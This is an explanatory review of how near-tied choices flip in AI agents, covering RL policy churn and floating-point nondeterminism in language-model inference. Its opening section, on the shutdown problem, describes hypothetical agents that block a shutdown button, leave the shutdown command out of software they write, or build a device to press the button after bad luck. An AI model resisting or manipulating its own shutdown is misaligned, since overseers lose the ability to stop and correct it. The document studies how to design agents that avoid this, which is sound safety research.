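Some proposals for controlling advanced agents deliberately make two outcomes tie. The *shutdown problem* is how to build a useful agent that switches off when people press a button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the press. An agent that expects a score of 10 if it keeps working and 4 if someone shuts it down has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutdown were worth 15, the agent would have a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving badly.

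Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examine a method from Armstrong called *utility indifference*, which keeps the two outcomes equal. Setting the value of shutdown to 10 once and for all wouldn't work, because the agent might win a lottery and expect far more from continuing. Instead, the method recalculates a correction for every action a:

f(a) = (expected normal score if nobody presses the button) − (expected shutdown score if someone does).

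When someone presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown score plus f(a). Its expected total is then the same whether or not the press happens, so it won't give up any score to change the probability of a press. If tampering with the button would lower its expected total by 0.01, the 2ε result implies that score changes below 0.005 can't reverse the choice to leave the button alone. But if tampering doesn't lower the total, the two actions tie, and the tie-breaking rule decides whether the agent tampers.

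Soares and colleagues prove that this agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. They object that it won't give up anything to preserve its ability to shut down, and that if it writes software for heavy machinery, it will leave out the shutdown command to save the slightest effort. It will do so however badly the shutdown score rates that omission, because the correction fully offsets the lower score.

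The agent also has a reason to press the button after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so its expected score is 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected score without a press then rises to 10, and the correction gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button. Soares and colleagues think a different kind of reasoning about what would have happened might fix this second problem, but they expect the first to be harder to fix because the compensation is central to the method.

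Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, distinguishes two ways an agent can lack a preference between options. An *indifferent* agent gains a preference as soon as either option improves or worsens at all. An agent with a *preferential gap* may still have no preference after a small change. Thornley gives examples in a blog post also called *The shutdown problem*. Someone offered two envelopes with three dollars in each is indifferent, and adding a dollar to one makes them prefer it. Someone torn between careers as an accountant and a clown may stay torn after a small rise in either salary.

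Indifference is too fragile to solve the shutdown problem. Suppose an agent prefers a long run that earns $2 to an equally long run that earns $1. If it is indifferent between a short run and the $1 run, it must prefer the $2 run to the short one. It can be indifferent between the short run and at most one of the long runs, so it will usually have some reason to seek or avoid shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls exact equality a "knife edge" and proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. These agents would have no preference between runs of different lengths, even if one of the runs were improved, and would choose between them at random.

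No single score per option can represent such an agent, because the short run would have to score the same as both the $1 run and the $2 run, whose scores differ. *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* reaches the same conclusion by starting from the behaviour we want, where the agent spends resources to get better results while it is running but spends nothing to move between running and shutdown.

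In the blog post's worked example, the agent can leave the button alone or block it. Leaving it alone gives a 90% chance of early shutdown with a total of 1 and a 10% chance of late shutdown with a total of 3. Blocking it makes late shutdown 90% likely but lowers each total by 1, to 0 and 2. An agent that maximises the expected total will block the button, because blocking gives 1.8 and leaving it alone gives 1.2. But for either time of shutdown, leaving the button alone gives 1 more. *The shutdown problem* adds the principle that the agent should choose on that basis, so it leaves the button alone.

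Critics object that agents with gaps in their preferences can trade themselves into a worse position. Suppose an agent has no preference between pistachio ice cream and mint, with or without chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint. It could swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than it started with. An agent that keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative would refuse the first swap. Thornley points out that it isn't always obvious which option counts as the current one, and suggests instead that the agent make a plan and stick to it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems against the claim that gaps force agents into such losing strategies.

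Some philosophers think it is irrational for preferences to depend on past events, as they must for an agent to stick to a plan. Thornley replies that an engineer only needs to know whether an agent can have such preferences. That seems right, but hysteresis is still a practical problem because testers have to know an agent's history to predict its choice.

An agent that won't give anything up to delay shutdown presumably won't give anything up to repair a broken shutdown button either. Soares and colleagues wanted the agent to repair the button, or at least report the fault, while Thornley aims only to stop the agent from resisting shutdown. Thornley and co-authors have trained simple agents to choose at random between short and long runs, and the method worked well. However, the randomness depends on how the agent turns its scores into actions. If engineers trained a network to choose each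 length half the time and then ran it at T = 0, it would choose the same length every time. By Thornley's definition, it would then prefer that length, and a tiny change in its logits could reverse the preference.

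## Experiments on reinforcement learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent changes its scores thousands or millions of times during training, usually by a small amount each time. Comparing its top-scoring actions just before and after an update directly measures the flip rate.

### Policy churn

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports this comparison for two agents that learned to play 15 Atari video games. The agents, DoubleDQN and a variant of R2D2, both build on *DQN* (deep Q-network), a 2013 method in which a neural network computes a score for every joystick action from the game screen. The agent takes the highest-scoring action, except on a small share of steps where it tries a random one.

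These agents keep two copies of their network. The *online network* learns continuously, while the *target network* is an older copy that supplies the estimates of future reward used in learning. The program periodically overwrites the target network with the online one, so after the next update the two networks differ by only that update. At those moments, Schaul and colleagues took batches of past situations from the agent's memory and counted how often the two networks gave the top score to different actions.

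A single update changed the top action in about 9% of situations for DoubleDQN and about 6% for R2D2. Schaul and colleagues call this *policy churn*. An agent like DQN makes about ten million updates, so at roughly 10% per update, its top action in an average situation changes about a million times. Late in training on Pong, when the agent was playing about as well as possible, each update still changed the top action in about 5% of situations.

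Schaul and colleagues informally asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of DQN, how many updates it would take to change the top action in 10% of situations. The median guess was 1,000, and the guesses ranged from 1 to 1,000,000, but the measured number was about 1. By comparison, a network learning to read handwritten digits changed its label for an average image about ten times during all of its training.

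When Schaul and colleagues compared versions of R2D2 separated by more updates, the share of changed actions rose quickly and then levelled off, generally between 20% and 60%. Versions 100 updates apart differed only slightly more than versions 20 updates apart. If the agent were reshuffling all 18 actions at random, the share would approach 94%. These figures fit Schaul and colleagues' view that churn affects only some situations. However, a share near 50% could also mean that two nearly tied actions keep swapping places in every situation, so the games that levelled off near 20% are better evidence for their view.

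### Small margins or large score changes?

If an update changes the top action in 9% of situations, the 2ε test implies that at least 9% of situations had margins small enough for the update to overcome. The margins may have been tiny, or the update may have been large.

Schaul and colleagues describe a simple case in which tiny differences in score are enough to change an agent's top action. Two actions are both worth almost exactly 10 points. The agent's estimates start near zero, with the second action slightly ahead, and it updates them in turn, in small steps. Each update puts the action just adjusted in the lead, so the top action changes every time. With smaller steps, the agent needs more updates to get near 10, so the top action flips more times in total, even though each score change is smaller.

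To find out what causes churn in practice, Schaul and colleagues changed one part of the set-up at a time.

| What they changed | Effect on churn |
|---|---|
| Gave the agent redundant actions | Little effect |
| Fixed the policy that generates the training data | Stayed high |
| Also fixed the values the network learns to predict | Similar |
| Used a learning rule that widens action gaps | Fell substantially |
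| Trained only the network's last layer | Fell sharply |

In some games, several joystick actions can do the same thing, so flips between them would be harmless. To test for this, Schaul and colleagues gave the R2D2 agent three copies of every action. Its flips weren't concentrated among the copies, and most were between actions that do different things.

Actions that do different things can still be equally good, though. In a small game called Catch, the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. While the ball is high up, the paddle's first move often doesn't matter. Catch is simple enough that the true value of every action can be calculated. Late in training, most of the churn was in situations where the true action gap was zero, and the agent's chosen action changed less and less often where the choice mattered. This is the most direct evidence in the study that small margins determine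 where flips happen.

The shifting data might have caused churn through a feedback loop, in which a changed policy leads to new experiences that change the policy again. To test this, Schaul and colleagues trained the agents normally for 50 million frames, then continued training on games played by a frozen copy. Churn stayed high, both in this test and when the network learned from the rewards the frozen copy later collected instead of from its own changing estimates.

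Churn fell most when Schaul and colleagues froze every layer except the last. The scores are then a linear function of fixed features, so training can change only how much weight each feature gets. Both versions of the network start this stage with the same scores and the same margins, so the drop in churn probably comes mainly from smaller score changes. They conclude that churn requires both noisy updates and a deep network in which any update can affect the scores in every situation. Each DoubleDQN update uses only 32 remembered steps but can shift the scores across the whole game.

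The gap-widening rule also reduced churn, as expected from the half-the-gap rule. Among agents trained with the same learning rule, those with larger gaps tended to have less churn. But changing the learning rule may also change how far the scores move, so it's unclear from this test how much of the reduction came from the wider gaps.

### Methods that widen the gap

Researchers were trying to widen action gaps before anyone had measured churn. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016) starts from an oddity in the usual definition of an action's value, which assumes that the agent takes the action once and behaves optimally from then on. But an agent that wrongly prefers an action will probably choose it again the next time it is in the same situation.

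Their example is an agent that is repeatedly offered cake. Eating it brings an immediate reward, but half the time it also leads to a bad state that the agent can never leave. Suppose refusing is worth 0, and eating once and then always refusing is worth −0.01, so the action gap is only 0.01. An agent that eats whenever it can loses a further discounted 0.01 each time it is offered cake again. With a discount factor of 0.99, its total value is −0.01/(1 − 0.495), or about −0.02.

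The *consistent Bellman operator* is the same as the ordinary Bellman update unless an action leaves the agent in the same situation. It then scores the action as if the agent will repeat it instead of switching to the best one. The cake's score falls to −0.02 while the score for refusing stays at 0, so the gap between them doubles.

In many tasks, the agent almost never returns to exactly the same situation. *Advantage learning*, which Baird proposed in 1999 and Bellemare and colleagues adapted, doesn't depend on such repeats. It lowers an action's score in proportion to how far it already is behind the leader:

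new Q(x, a) = ordinary update − α[V(x) − Q(x, a)],

where V(x) is the top score in situation x and α is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Suppose the ordinary method would settle on a gap of g between the best action and another. Under advantage learning, the gap settles at a value G, where G = g + αG, so

G = g/(1 − α).

With α = 0.9, every gap becomes ten times as large. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the agent still ends up choosing the best actions if it can store an exact score for every action in every situation.

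One experiment tested the consistent operator on a simulated bicycle, which the agent has to balance while riding to a goal a kilometre away. The agent acts a hundred times a second, so the gaps between its actions' values are small. It stored values at only ten points along each of six dimensions and estimated the values in between. With the ordinary operator, early policies circled the goal forever. The agent learned sooner to balance and to reach the goal when it used the consistent operator.

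Replacing only DQN's learning rule with advantage learning gave significantly better scores on 37 of 60 Atari games and worse scores on one. In a longer set of runs, the median improvement was 8.4% and the average was 27.0%, so a few games account for much of the gain. A variant that also favours repeating the same action, much like hysteresis, had a median improvement of 9.1% and an average of 32.5%.

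Wider gaps may explain only part of these gains. DQN tends to overestimate values, because taking the highest of several noisy scores favours those that are too high by chance. Advantage learning produced lower and more realistic estimates in Space Invaders, and Bellemare and colleagues suggest that it reduces this bias.

Widening the gap doesn't prevent every flip. If two actions are exactly tied, g and G are both zero. A wider gap also doesn't help when a change in the rewards makes a different action best. With exact scores, the ordinary method and advantage learning both end up choosing the best action for the rewards they are given, so the choice flips under either method. The wider gap protects against errors that don't grow with it, such as rounding or a network's approximation errors.

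Zhang, Gan and Tan (2022) found in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* that a wider gap can also slow learning. Early in training, the action with the top score is often the wrong one. Advantage learning then lowers the score of the best action, which makes the mistake harder to correct.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this on a row of 11 positions where the agent can try to move left or right. The agent gains 1 point per step in the right half and loses 1 point per step in most of the left half, but it gains 3 points per step at the far left end. The best policy is always to go left, although going right looks better at first. Their alternative, *clipped advantage learning*, lowers an action's score only when it is already close to the top one.

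| Learning rule | Rounds needed to find the best policy | Average gap after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bellman update | 78 | 1.65 |
| Clipped advantage learning | 113 | 15.71 |
| Advantage learning | 138 | 163.33 |

Advantage learning made the average gap about a hundred times as large but needed almost twice as many rounds. On six small video games, it scored an average of 20% higher than DQN, and the clipped version scored an average of 46% higher than DQN. These averages come from only five runs per game, and advantage learning did slightly worse than DQN on two of the games. A moderate gap seems to be a better target than the widest possible one, at least while the agent is still learning which action is best.

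### When learning leads to a tie

The near-ties discussed so far come from the task, but learning can also create them. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) reports that Gordon first observed in 1996 that an agent using Sarsa, a standard method, could switch between policies forever. In 2001 he showed that the network weights stay within a bounded region, but this result gives little information about how good the policies in that region are.

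Young and Sutton explain the problem with a small example. An agent chooses between two routes with two stops each. The left route is worth 0 points in total, and the right route is worth 2. The agent can't store a separate value for every stop, so the first stop on each route shares a value with the second stop on the other. The true values of the remaining rewards are 0 and then 1 along the left route, and 2 and then 3 along the right.

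While the agent goes left, it learns the values 0 and 1. Because of the sharing, the first stop on the right now also has a value of 1. This is higher than 0, so the agent switches to the right. There it learns the values 2 and 3, and the first stop on the left gets a value of 3. This is higher than 2, so the agent switches back. Its values are always exact for the route it is taking but wrong for the other route.

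In this version, the agent relearns its values completely before each choice, so the score changes are large. If an agent instead learns gradually and takes the right route a fraction ρ of the time, the best shared values are 3ρ for the left route and 1 + ρ for the right. Going right more often therefore raises the left route's score faster than the right's. Both scores equal 1.5 when ρ is one half, and from then on even small updates can flip the choice.

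Young and Sutton tested this with Q-learning, a standard method that mostly chooses the action with the highest score, and found that the agent's policy kept oscillating. Two other agents, which used softmax policies, settled on a random mixture of the two routes, with their scores about equal. Randomness stopped the oscillation but didn't lead to the better policy. An agent that takes each route half the time earns 1 point on average, when it could earn 2.

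The same thing happened with neural networks that were too small for the task. In 30 runs of DQN with two hidden units, the two scores converged to nearly the same value, and the policy kept switching. With four hidden units, the agent learned to perform well. The convergence is a problem for the average-case bounds given earlier, because a margin condition that holds at the start of training may fail once learning has pushed the scores together.

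Stable choices can be bad too. Young and Sutton rearranged the rewards so that the left route always looks better by a large margin, 1 point, whichever route the agent has been taking. All three of their learning methods consistently settled on the left route and earned 0 instead of 2.

Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Does DQN Learn?*, looked for such failures in a wider range of tasks. They generated 100 random tasks, each with ten situations and ten actions, and compared DQN's greedy policy before and after training. The final policy was worse than the initial random one in more than half of the runs, and significantly worse in about 20%.

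Poor settings or too little training could have caused these results, so Gopalan and Thoppe also studied a much simpler case with two situations and two actions. They replaced the neural network with a linear function of two weights that could represent the optimal values exactly, and started the agent close to the best policy. Of three runs from the same starting point, one found the best policy, one settled on a worse policy, and one kept switching between two worse policies.

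The possible weights can be divided into regions, one for each greedy policy. Within a region, the average update pulls the weights towards a fixed point. If that point lies inside the region, the weights can settle there, even if the policy is a bad one. At a boundary between regions, two actions tie and the pull changes direction abruptly. If the pull on each side is towards the boundary, the weights reach it and slide along it until the two pulls cancel out.

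At that point, the weights and scores converge. The updates shrink, but the greedy policy keeps switching because the weights keep crossing the boundary. Score changes eventually stay within any bound we choose, however small, but the flips continue, so more training can't stop them.

DQN has matched human players on many Atari games, which have far more structure than random tasks, so these results don't mean that it usually fails. Gopalan and Thoppe also prove that an agent with a separate score for every action in every situation reaches the optimal values under standard conditions. The problem arises when the agent has to share what it learns between situations and its greedy choices also determine what it learns from.

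Schaul and colleagues doubt that this kind of oscillation explains churn on Atari. Their networks should be large enough to represent the values reasonably well, and networks with more trainable layers had more churn.

### Is churn useful?

An agent has to try different actions to find out which ones work, and churn may help it do so. Schaul and colleagues tested this by changing how DoubleDQN chose its actions during training. Normally, it acts on the scores of the constantly changing online network and takes a random action 1% of the time. In many games, it learned just as well without the random actions. To remove most of the churn from its behaviour, they made it act on the target network, which changes only once every 120,000 frames. This sometimes reduced performance even with the random actions. When they removed the random actions as well, performance often collapsed.

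Churn may be a better way to explore than occasional random actions. The next greedy move often undoes a single random one, whereas a changed policy can follow an alternative for several steps. Churn also tends to favour actions the agent already rates almost as highly as the best, which helps in games where a random move can be fatal. But a stuck agent may need to try actions it rates much lower.

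The benefit doesn't extend to every agent. R2D2 also has a lot of churn, but without random actions it did worse in about half of the games. Schaul and colleagues suggest this is partly because it makes far fewer updates, and so tries far fewer policies.

Even DoubleDQN has much more churn than it needs, since it kept most of the benefit of churn when it chose actions using a copy of the network that changed only about once every 1,000 updates. Advantage learning has less churn, but it also trained successfully without random actions and scored higher than the ordinary method. Reducing churn therefore doesn't have to harm exploration, as long as some churn remains or the agent has another way to try new actions.

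Once training is over, the agent no longer needs to explore, and churn from learning can stop. In preliminary tests on another type of agent, IMPALA, churn fell to zero as Schaul and colleagues gradually reduced the learning step size to zero. But someone still has to choose which version of the agent to keep. On Pong, two versions one update apart can play equally well and still prefer different actions in 5% of situations, so checking one version's individual actions isn't enough to predict the other's.

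## Language models with unchanged weights

Each update to a game-playing agent changes its weights, and some updates change its scores far more than others. A trained language model allows a cleaner experiment because its weights stay fixed. Engineers can run it twice on the same text, changing only how the computer does the arithmetic. The logits then differ slightly, so any change in the top-scoring token must come from those differences.

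### Why identical weights give different logits

Computers usually store a model's numbers in a *floating-point* format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, while FP16 and BF16 save memory and time by using 16. BF16 covers a much wider range of sizes than FP16 but keeps fewer digits, so its rounding errors are about eight times as large.

Because of rounding, a total can depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, which has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1. In FP32, both orders give the same total.

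A logit is the result of a long series of sums like this. The programs that run language models almost never add numbers in the order in which the processors on a GPU (the type of chip that runs most language models) happen to finish. For this reason, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) rejected the common explanation that the order changes because the GPU's many processors finish at unpredictable times and the chip adds their results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues also blame the scheduling of parallel work. But when the lab repeated one large multiplication on a GPU a thousand times, the results matched to the last digit. Wu and Xu reran 25 prompts on each of nine set-ups and also got exactly the same logits each time.

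The order of the additions changes because the batch size changes. A large batch has enough sums to keep every processor busy, so each processor calculates whole sums on its own. In a small batch, some processors would sit idle, so the program splits each sum between several of them and combines the parts at the end. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. A user who sends the same prompt twice can therefore get different logits, although the server would return identical results if it received the same set of requests again.

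The effect of batching can disappear at particular text lengths and batch sizes. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* compared a small model's logits when it processed a text alone and in a batch. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the margin at about 54% of token choices, but a batch of 32 changed none. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch size had any effect. Someone who tested only 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that batching makes no difference, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without the text length and batch size.

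### How flips scale with precision

The same paper measured one small model in all three formats, comparing solo runs with a batch of 32 on 32,640 token choices.

| Format | Smallest nonzero change in the margin | Size that 99.9% of changes don't exceed | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 320 |
| FP16 | 0.0078 | 0.047 | 45 |
| FP32 | 0.000001 | 0.00006 | 0 |

FP16 keeps three more binary digits than BF16, and the changes in the margin were exactly 2³ = 8 times smaller. The number of flips fell about sevenfold. This is close to the eightfold drop predicted by a margin condition with ζ = 1, which makes the flip rate proportional to the size of the score changes. It also predicts far less than one flip in FP32, and there were none.

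The flips also occurred at small margins, as the theory predicts. All 62 flips in the FP16 test described at the start had margins below 0.05, though only 4.3% of the token choices had margins that small.

### Which prompts flip

Wu and Xu tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They recorded all the logits for the first token of each answer in nine set-ups, which differed in number format, batch size, serving program and the method of computing *attention*, the step that sets how much each earlier token influences the current one. The usual *fused* method keeps its intermediate results in FP32, while the *eager* method rounds them to the working format partway through.

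The reference was an FP32 version with fused attention. Switching it to eager attention changed the logits by less than 0.0001 on average and flipped no choices. The table groups flips in the other set-ups by the reference margin.

| Set-up | Average ε | Flips with margin below 0.5 (62 prompts) | Flips with margin 0.5 to 1 (62 prompts) | Flips with margin 1 or more (376 prompts) | Overall flip rate |
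|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (two set-ups) | 0.03 | 3 each | 0 | 0 | 0.6% |
| BF16, fused attention (three set-ups) | 0.26 | 6 to 9 | 0 | 0 | 1.2–1.8% |
| BF16 with 8-bit weights | 0.97 | 19 | 3 | 0 | 4.4% |
| BF16, eager attention | 2.07 | 22 | 5 | 10 | 7.4% |

Of the 500 prompts, 39 had a margin below 0.25, and every flip in the five set-ups in the first two rows was on one of these. No set-up flipped more than nine of them.

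The 2ε test is much more cautious. With ε at 0.26, it can't rule out a flip for any margin up to 0.52, so it would flag at least 62 prompts to catch at most nine flips. Much of this caution comes from tokens that have no chance of being chosen, because changes in their scores still count towards ε.

Eager attention in BF16 changed the logits much more than the other set-ups did. On one prompt in twenty, ε was about 4.9 or higher, and its largest value was 14.35. When scores can change that much, a margin of 1 is a near-tie, so the results fit the pattern even though ten of the 37 flips were on prompts with margins of 1 or more.

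The weights in the 8-bit row are slightly different because Wu and Xu rounded each one to an 8-bit format. The other rows change only the arithmetic. Changing the batch size from 1 to 50 in BF16, with everything else fixed, flipped the outcome for five of the 500 prompts. Switching between two serving programs, Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM, with the same format and a batch size of 1, also flipped five.

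Wu and Xu also used these results to check their softmax bounds. They compared 14 pairs of set-ups on every prompt, and none of the 7,000 comparisons exceeded the limits on total variation distance or KL divergence. A violation would have meant a mistake in the proof or the measurements, so how far the distances fell below the limit is more informative. The average total variation distance was about 7% of the average limit, ε/(2T).

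An average over all prompts can hide a higher rate of change among near-ties. Wu and Xu's rule allowed the probabilities of sampled tokens to change by more than about 5%, on average, on at most 15% of prompts. Across all 500 prompts, the three BF16 set-ups with fused attention passed, with rates of 9% to 11%. On the 62 prompts with margins below 0.5, the rates were 27% to 34%. A test set with few near-ties could therefore make a change look safer than it is. These figures cover only one model and the first token of its answers to short questions, so they don't measure flip rates in longer text.

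### Small margins in reasoning models

A *reasoning model* writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Yuan and colleagues tested two such models and two ordinary ones, with each model always choosing the top-scoring token. They ran each model in 12 settings, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32).

In one example, two BF16 runs produced identical text until one gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The second run therefore continued with "have" instead of "know". The difference between the two tokens' logits was about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step can turn such a lead into a tie when the logits are in that range. Coarse rounding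 can also create exact ties between logits that FP32 would keep apart, which leaves the choice to the tie-breaking rule.

Yuan and colleagues found that the top two probabilities were often very close in the reasoning models. They measured these gaps in FP32, so the near-ties weren't just a product of coarse rounding. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that one of the same models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a margin below 1 at 12.6% of token choices, compared with 7.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% for Qwen2.5-14B.

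The score changes themselves may be no larger in reasoning models. Fu and colleagues found that token probabilities varied by similar amounts in all four models they tested, one of which was a reasoning model, and on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. They conclude that the models' token probabilities and answer lengths probably explain why some models' text varies more than others'. Reasoning models have more near-ties and write more tokens, both of which make their text more likely to vary.

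More than 90% of the DeepSeek model's answers to a set of mathematics problems differed between at least two of the 12 settings in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Its accuracy on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation across settings of about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a few changed answers are enough to produce the BF16 spread.

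### Making the score changes smaller

Using FP32 throughout makes flips very rare, but Yuan and colleagues report that it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, *LayerCast*, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. With it, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between settings, and the model needed 34% less memory than with full FP32. However, when Chu and colleagues tried LayerCast on their own hardware, it more than quadrupled the running time for four of five models.

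Thinking Machines Lab instead adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Batching then has no effect on the logits, so it can't cause a flip even at an exact tie. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* reports that this roughly doubles the running time. However, the logits may still differ between machines, because a different GPU or software version may use a different order.

The overhead is easiest to justify for regression tests, where an engineer needs to know that a different answer came from the new version and not from a change in the number of other users.

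### Training for wider margins

Instead of shrinking the score changes, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* tries to make near-ties rarer. During further training, the model pays a penalty whenever its margin is below a target m:

penalty = max(0, m − margin).

The penalty applies to the model's top two tokens, even if both are wrong. An earlier version rewarded the correct token for scoring above its closest rival, but the median margin fell from 1.125 to 0.625 because training often moved a token from third or seventh place to just behind the leader.

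To choose m, the paper measured how much batching changes the margin, took the level that 99.9% of changes stay below, and doubled it. Its stated reason for doubling is that the leader may fall while the runner-up rises. But a change in the margin already includes both movements, so the undoubled figure would have been enough to withstand 99.9% of the changes. Still, doubling removed the most near-ties for each unit of lost prediction quality in four of the six models first tested.

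The main test used a model with half a billion parameters and a set of school mathematics problems. The first row shows the same training without the penalty.

| Target margin m | Flips | Median margin at a flip | Largest margin at a flip | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 197 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 35.9% |
| 0.375 | 177 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 34.7% |
| 0.75 | 139 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 33.5% |
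| 1.5 | 128 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 33.1% |

The strongest penalty reduced flips by 35% and lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The weakest lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, a difference small enough to be chance.

The remaining flips happened at the same margins as before. Training with the penalty made near-ties less common, which lowered c in the margin condition, but it didn't change the rounding errors, ε, so the model flipped just as easily at any near-tie that remained. A higher target m can't remove the remaining near-ties without making the model's predictions unacceptably worse, because some choices between words really are close. In a separate test, raising m to 3 worsened perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, by almost 40%.

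The benefit was also limited to the kind of text used in training. After training on mathematics, the model was no more consistent on programming problems. Training without any penalty can also provide some of the benefit. In an earlier test, ordinary training on relevant text reduced flips by 22% because it made the model more confident.

### Rechecking near-ties

Chu and colleagues keep the weights and the fast arithmetic unchanged and repeat only the risky token choices. They first found that, across five models and three sets of problems, batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of the token choices made before the two runs' texts had diverged.

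A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed and reuses them when processing later tokens. In the batched runs, the errors in these stored results stayed roughly level until the first flip, then jumped to at least 12 times their previous size. Because the errors did not noticeably build up before the flip, a method that catches each flip as it happens only needs to correct the current token and its stored results.

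*MarginGate* accepts a token if its margin is at least a threshold τ. Otherwise, a slower program with a fixed order of addition recomputes that step, and its result replaces the original if the two disagree. To choose τ for each model, Chu and colleagues tried several values and took the smallest one at which every test answer matched the reference.

| Model | 2 × largest measured ε | Threshold τ needed | Tokens rechecked | Added time | Added time if every token is rechecked |
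|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.03 | 1 | 4.9% | 9% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.81 | 4 | 18.6% | 29% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.26 | 4 | 15.1% | 24% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.42 | 8 | 29.2% | 50% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7.75 | 16 | 49.5% | 85% | 72% |

The method saves a lot of time when near-ties are rare. With the reasoning model, it had to recheck half of all tokens, and the prototype took longer than a rival system that rechecks everything. The prototype was slow partly because existing serving programs don't allow it to change stored results partway through an answer, so it has to go back and restart from the corrected token.

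By the 2ε result, a threshold just above twice the largest score change should catch every flip. For Llama-3.1-8B, that means any threshold above 1.81, yet at τ = 2 only 98.3% of answers matched the reference. For the reasoning model, a threshold of 8 should have been enough, but 2.5% of answers still differed. These results don't contradict the theorem, because Chu and colleagues measured ε only on a sample of prompts and among the 50 top-scoring tokens, so larger changes must have occurred elsewhere. A measured maximum is only an estimate of ε, and a threshold that worked for every test answer could still miss a flip on a new prompt.

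The reasoning model also had flips that don't look like near-ties. When a flip occurred in the other four models, the reference run's token was always among the batched run's top three. In the reasoning model, it was outside the top 50 in about 10% of flips, which can only happen if some of the scores changed a great deal.

Combining MarginGate with margin training would mean rechecking somewhat fewer tokens, but the system would still need about the same threshold. The threshold depends on the widest margin at which a flip can still happen, and margin training didn't reduce that margin.

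### Choices inside the network

Rounding can flip which token scores highest, but many large models also make choices inside the network. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each of many layers contains a set of smaller networks called experts. A component called a *router* scores the experts for every token, and only the top few process it. A *dense* model lacks this structure and uses all its weights for every token.

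The router's rule has the same weakness as argmax. If it selects four experts and the fourth and fifth scores are nearly tied, a rounding error can replace one expert with another. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes how this swap sends the token down a different computation path and can turn a tiny error into a large change in the output. *Miles v0.1* (2026) points out that such swaps can happen independently at every layer and for every token.

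Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much larger the changes become in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They loaded the same weights into a training program and a text-generation program, then compared the results at 6,000 points in the text. They tested a 24-layer mixture-of-experts model and a dense model from the same family.

| | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
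|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of logit changes | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| Share of changes above 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Largest change | 1.00 | 10.47 |

On average, the two programs chose different experts at 3.69 of the 24 layers. They chose the same experts at every layer for only 8% of the tokens examined. Logit changes were larger when the choices differed at more layers. Their standard deviation was 0.240 when the choices matched at every layer and 0.457 when they differed at seven or more.

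These comparisons don't prove that routing caused the whole difference. Even when the two programs routed a token the same way in all 24 layers, the changes were about three times as large as in the dense model. Different experts may have processed earlier tokens, which would affect the current one through the stored results. Yu and colleagues couldn't test this properly, because all the earlier routing matched for only 0.25% of tokens. The two models also differ in other ways. Yu and colleagues conclude that routing greatly amplifies the changes but isn't their only source.

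An experiment that controls the routing gives stronger evidence. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* introduced *routing replay*, which records the experts that one program uses and makes the other use the same ones. When *Relax* (2026) tried this on a 30-billion-parameter model, the mismatch between the two programs' log-probabilities fell by about 38%. Routing therefore caused a substantial part of the mismatch in that model.

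Replay is mainly useful in reinforcement learning, where engineers often generate text with one program and calculate the weight updates with another. *Miles v0.1* explains that if the programs choose different experts, an update can change an expert that had no part in producing the text. It cites a report that this can make training collapse, but in the *Relax* experiment, the model's rewards rose in the same way with and without replay.

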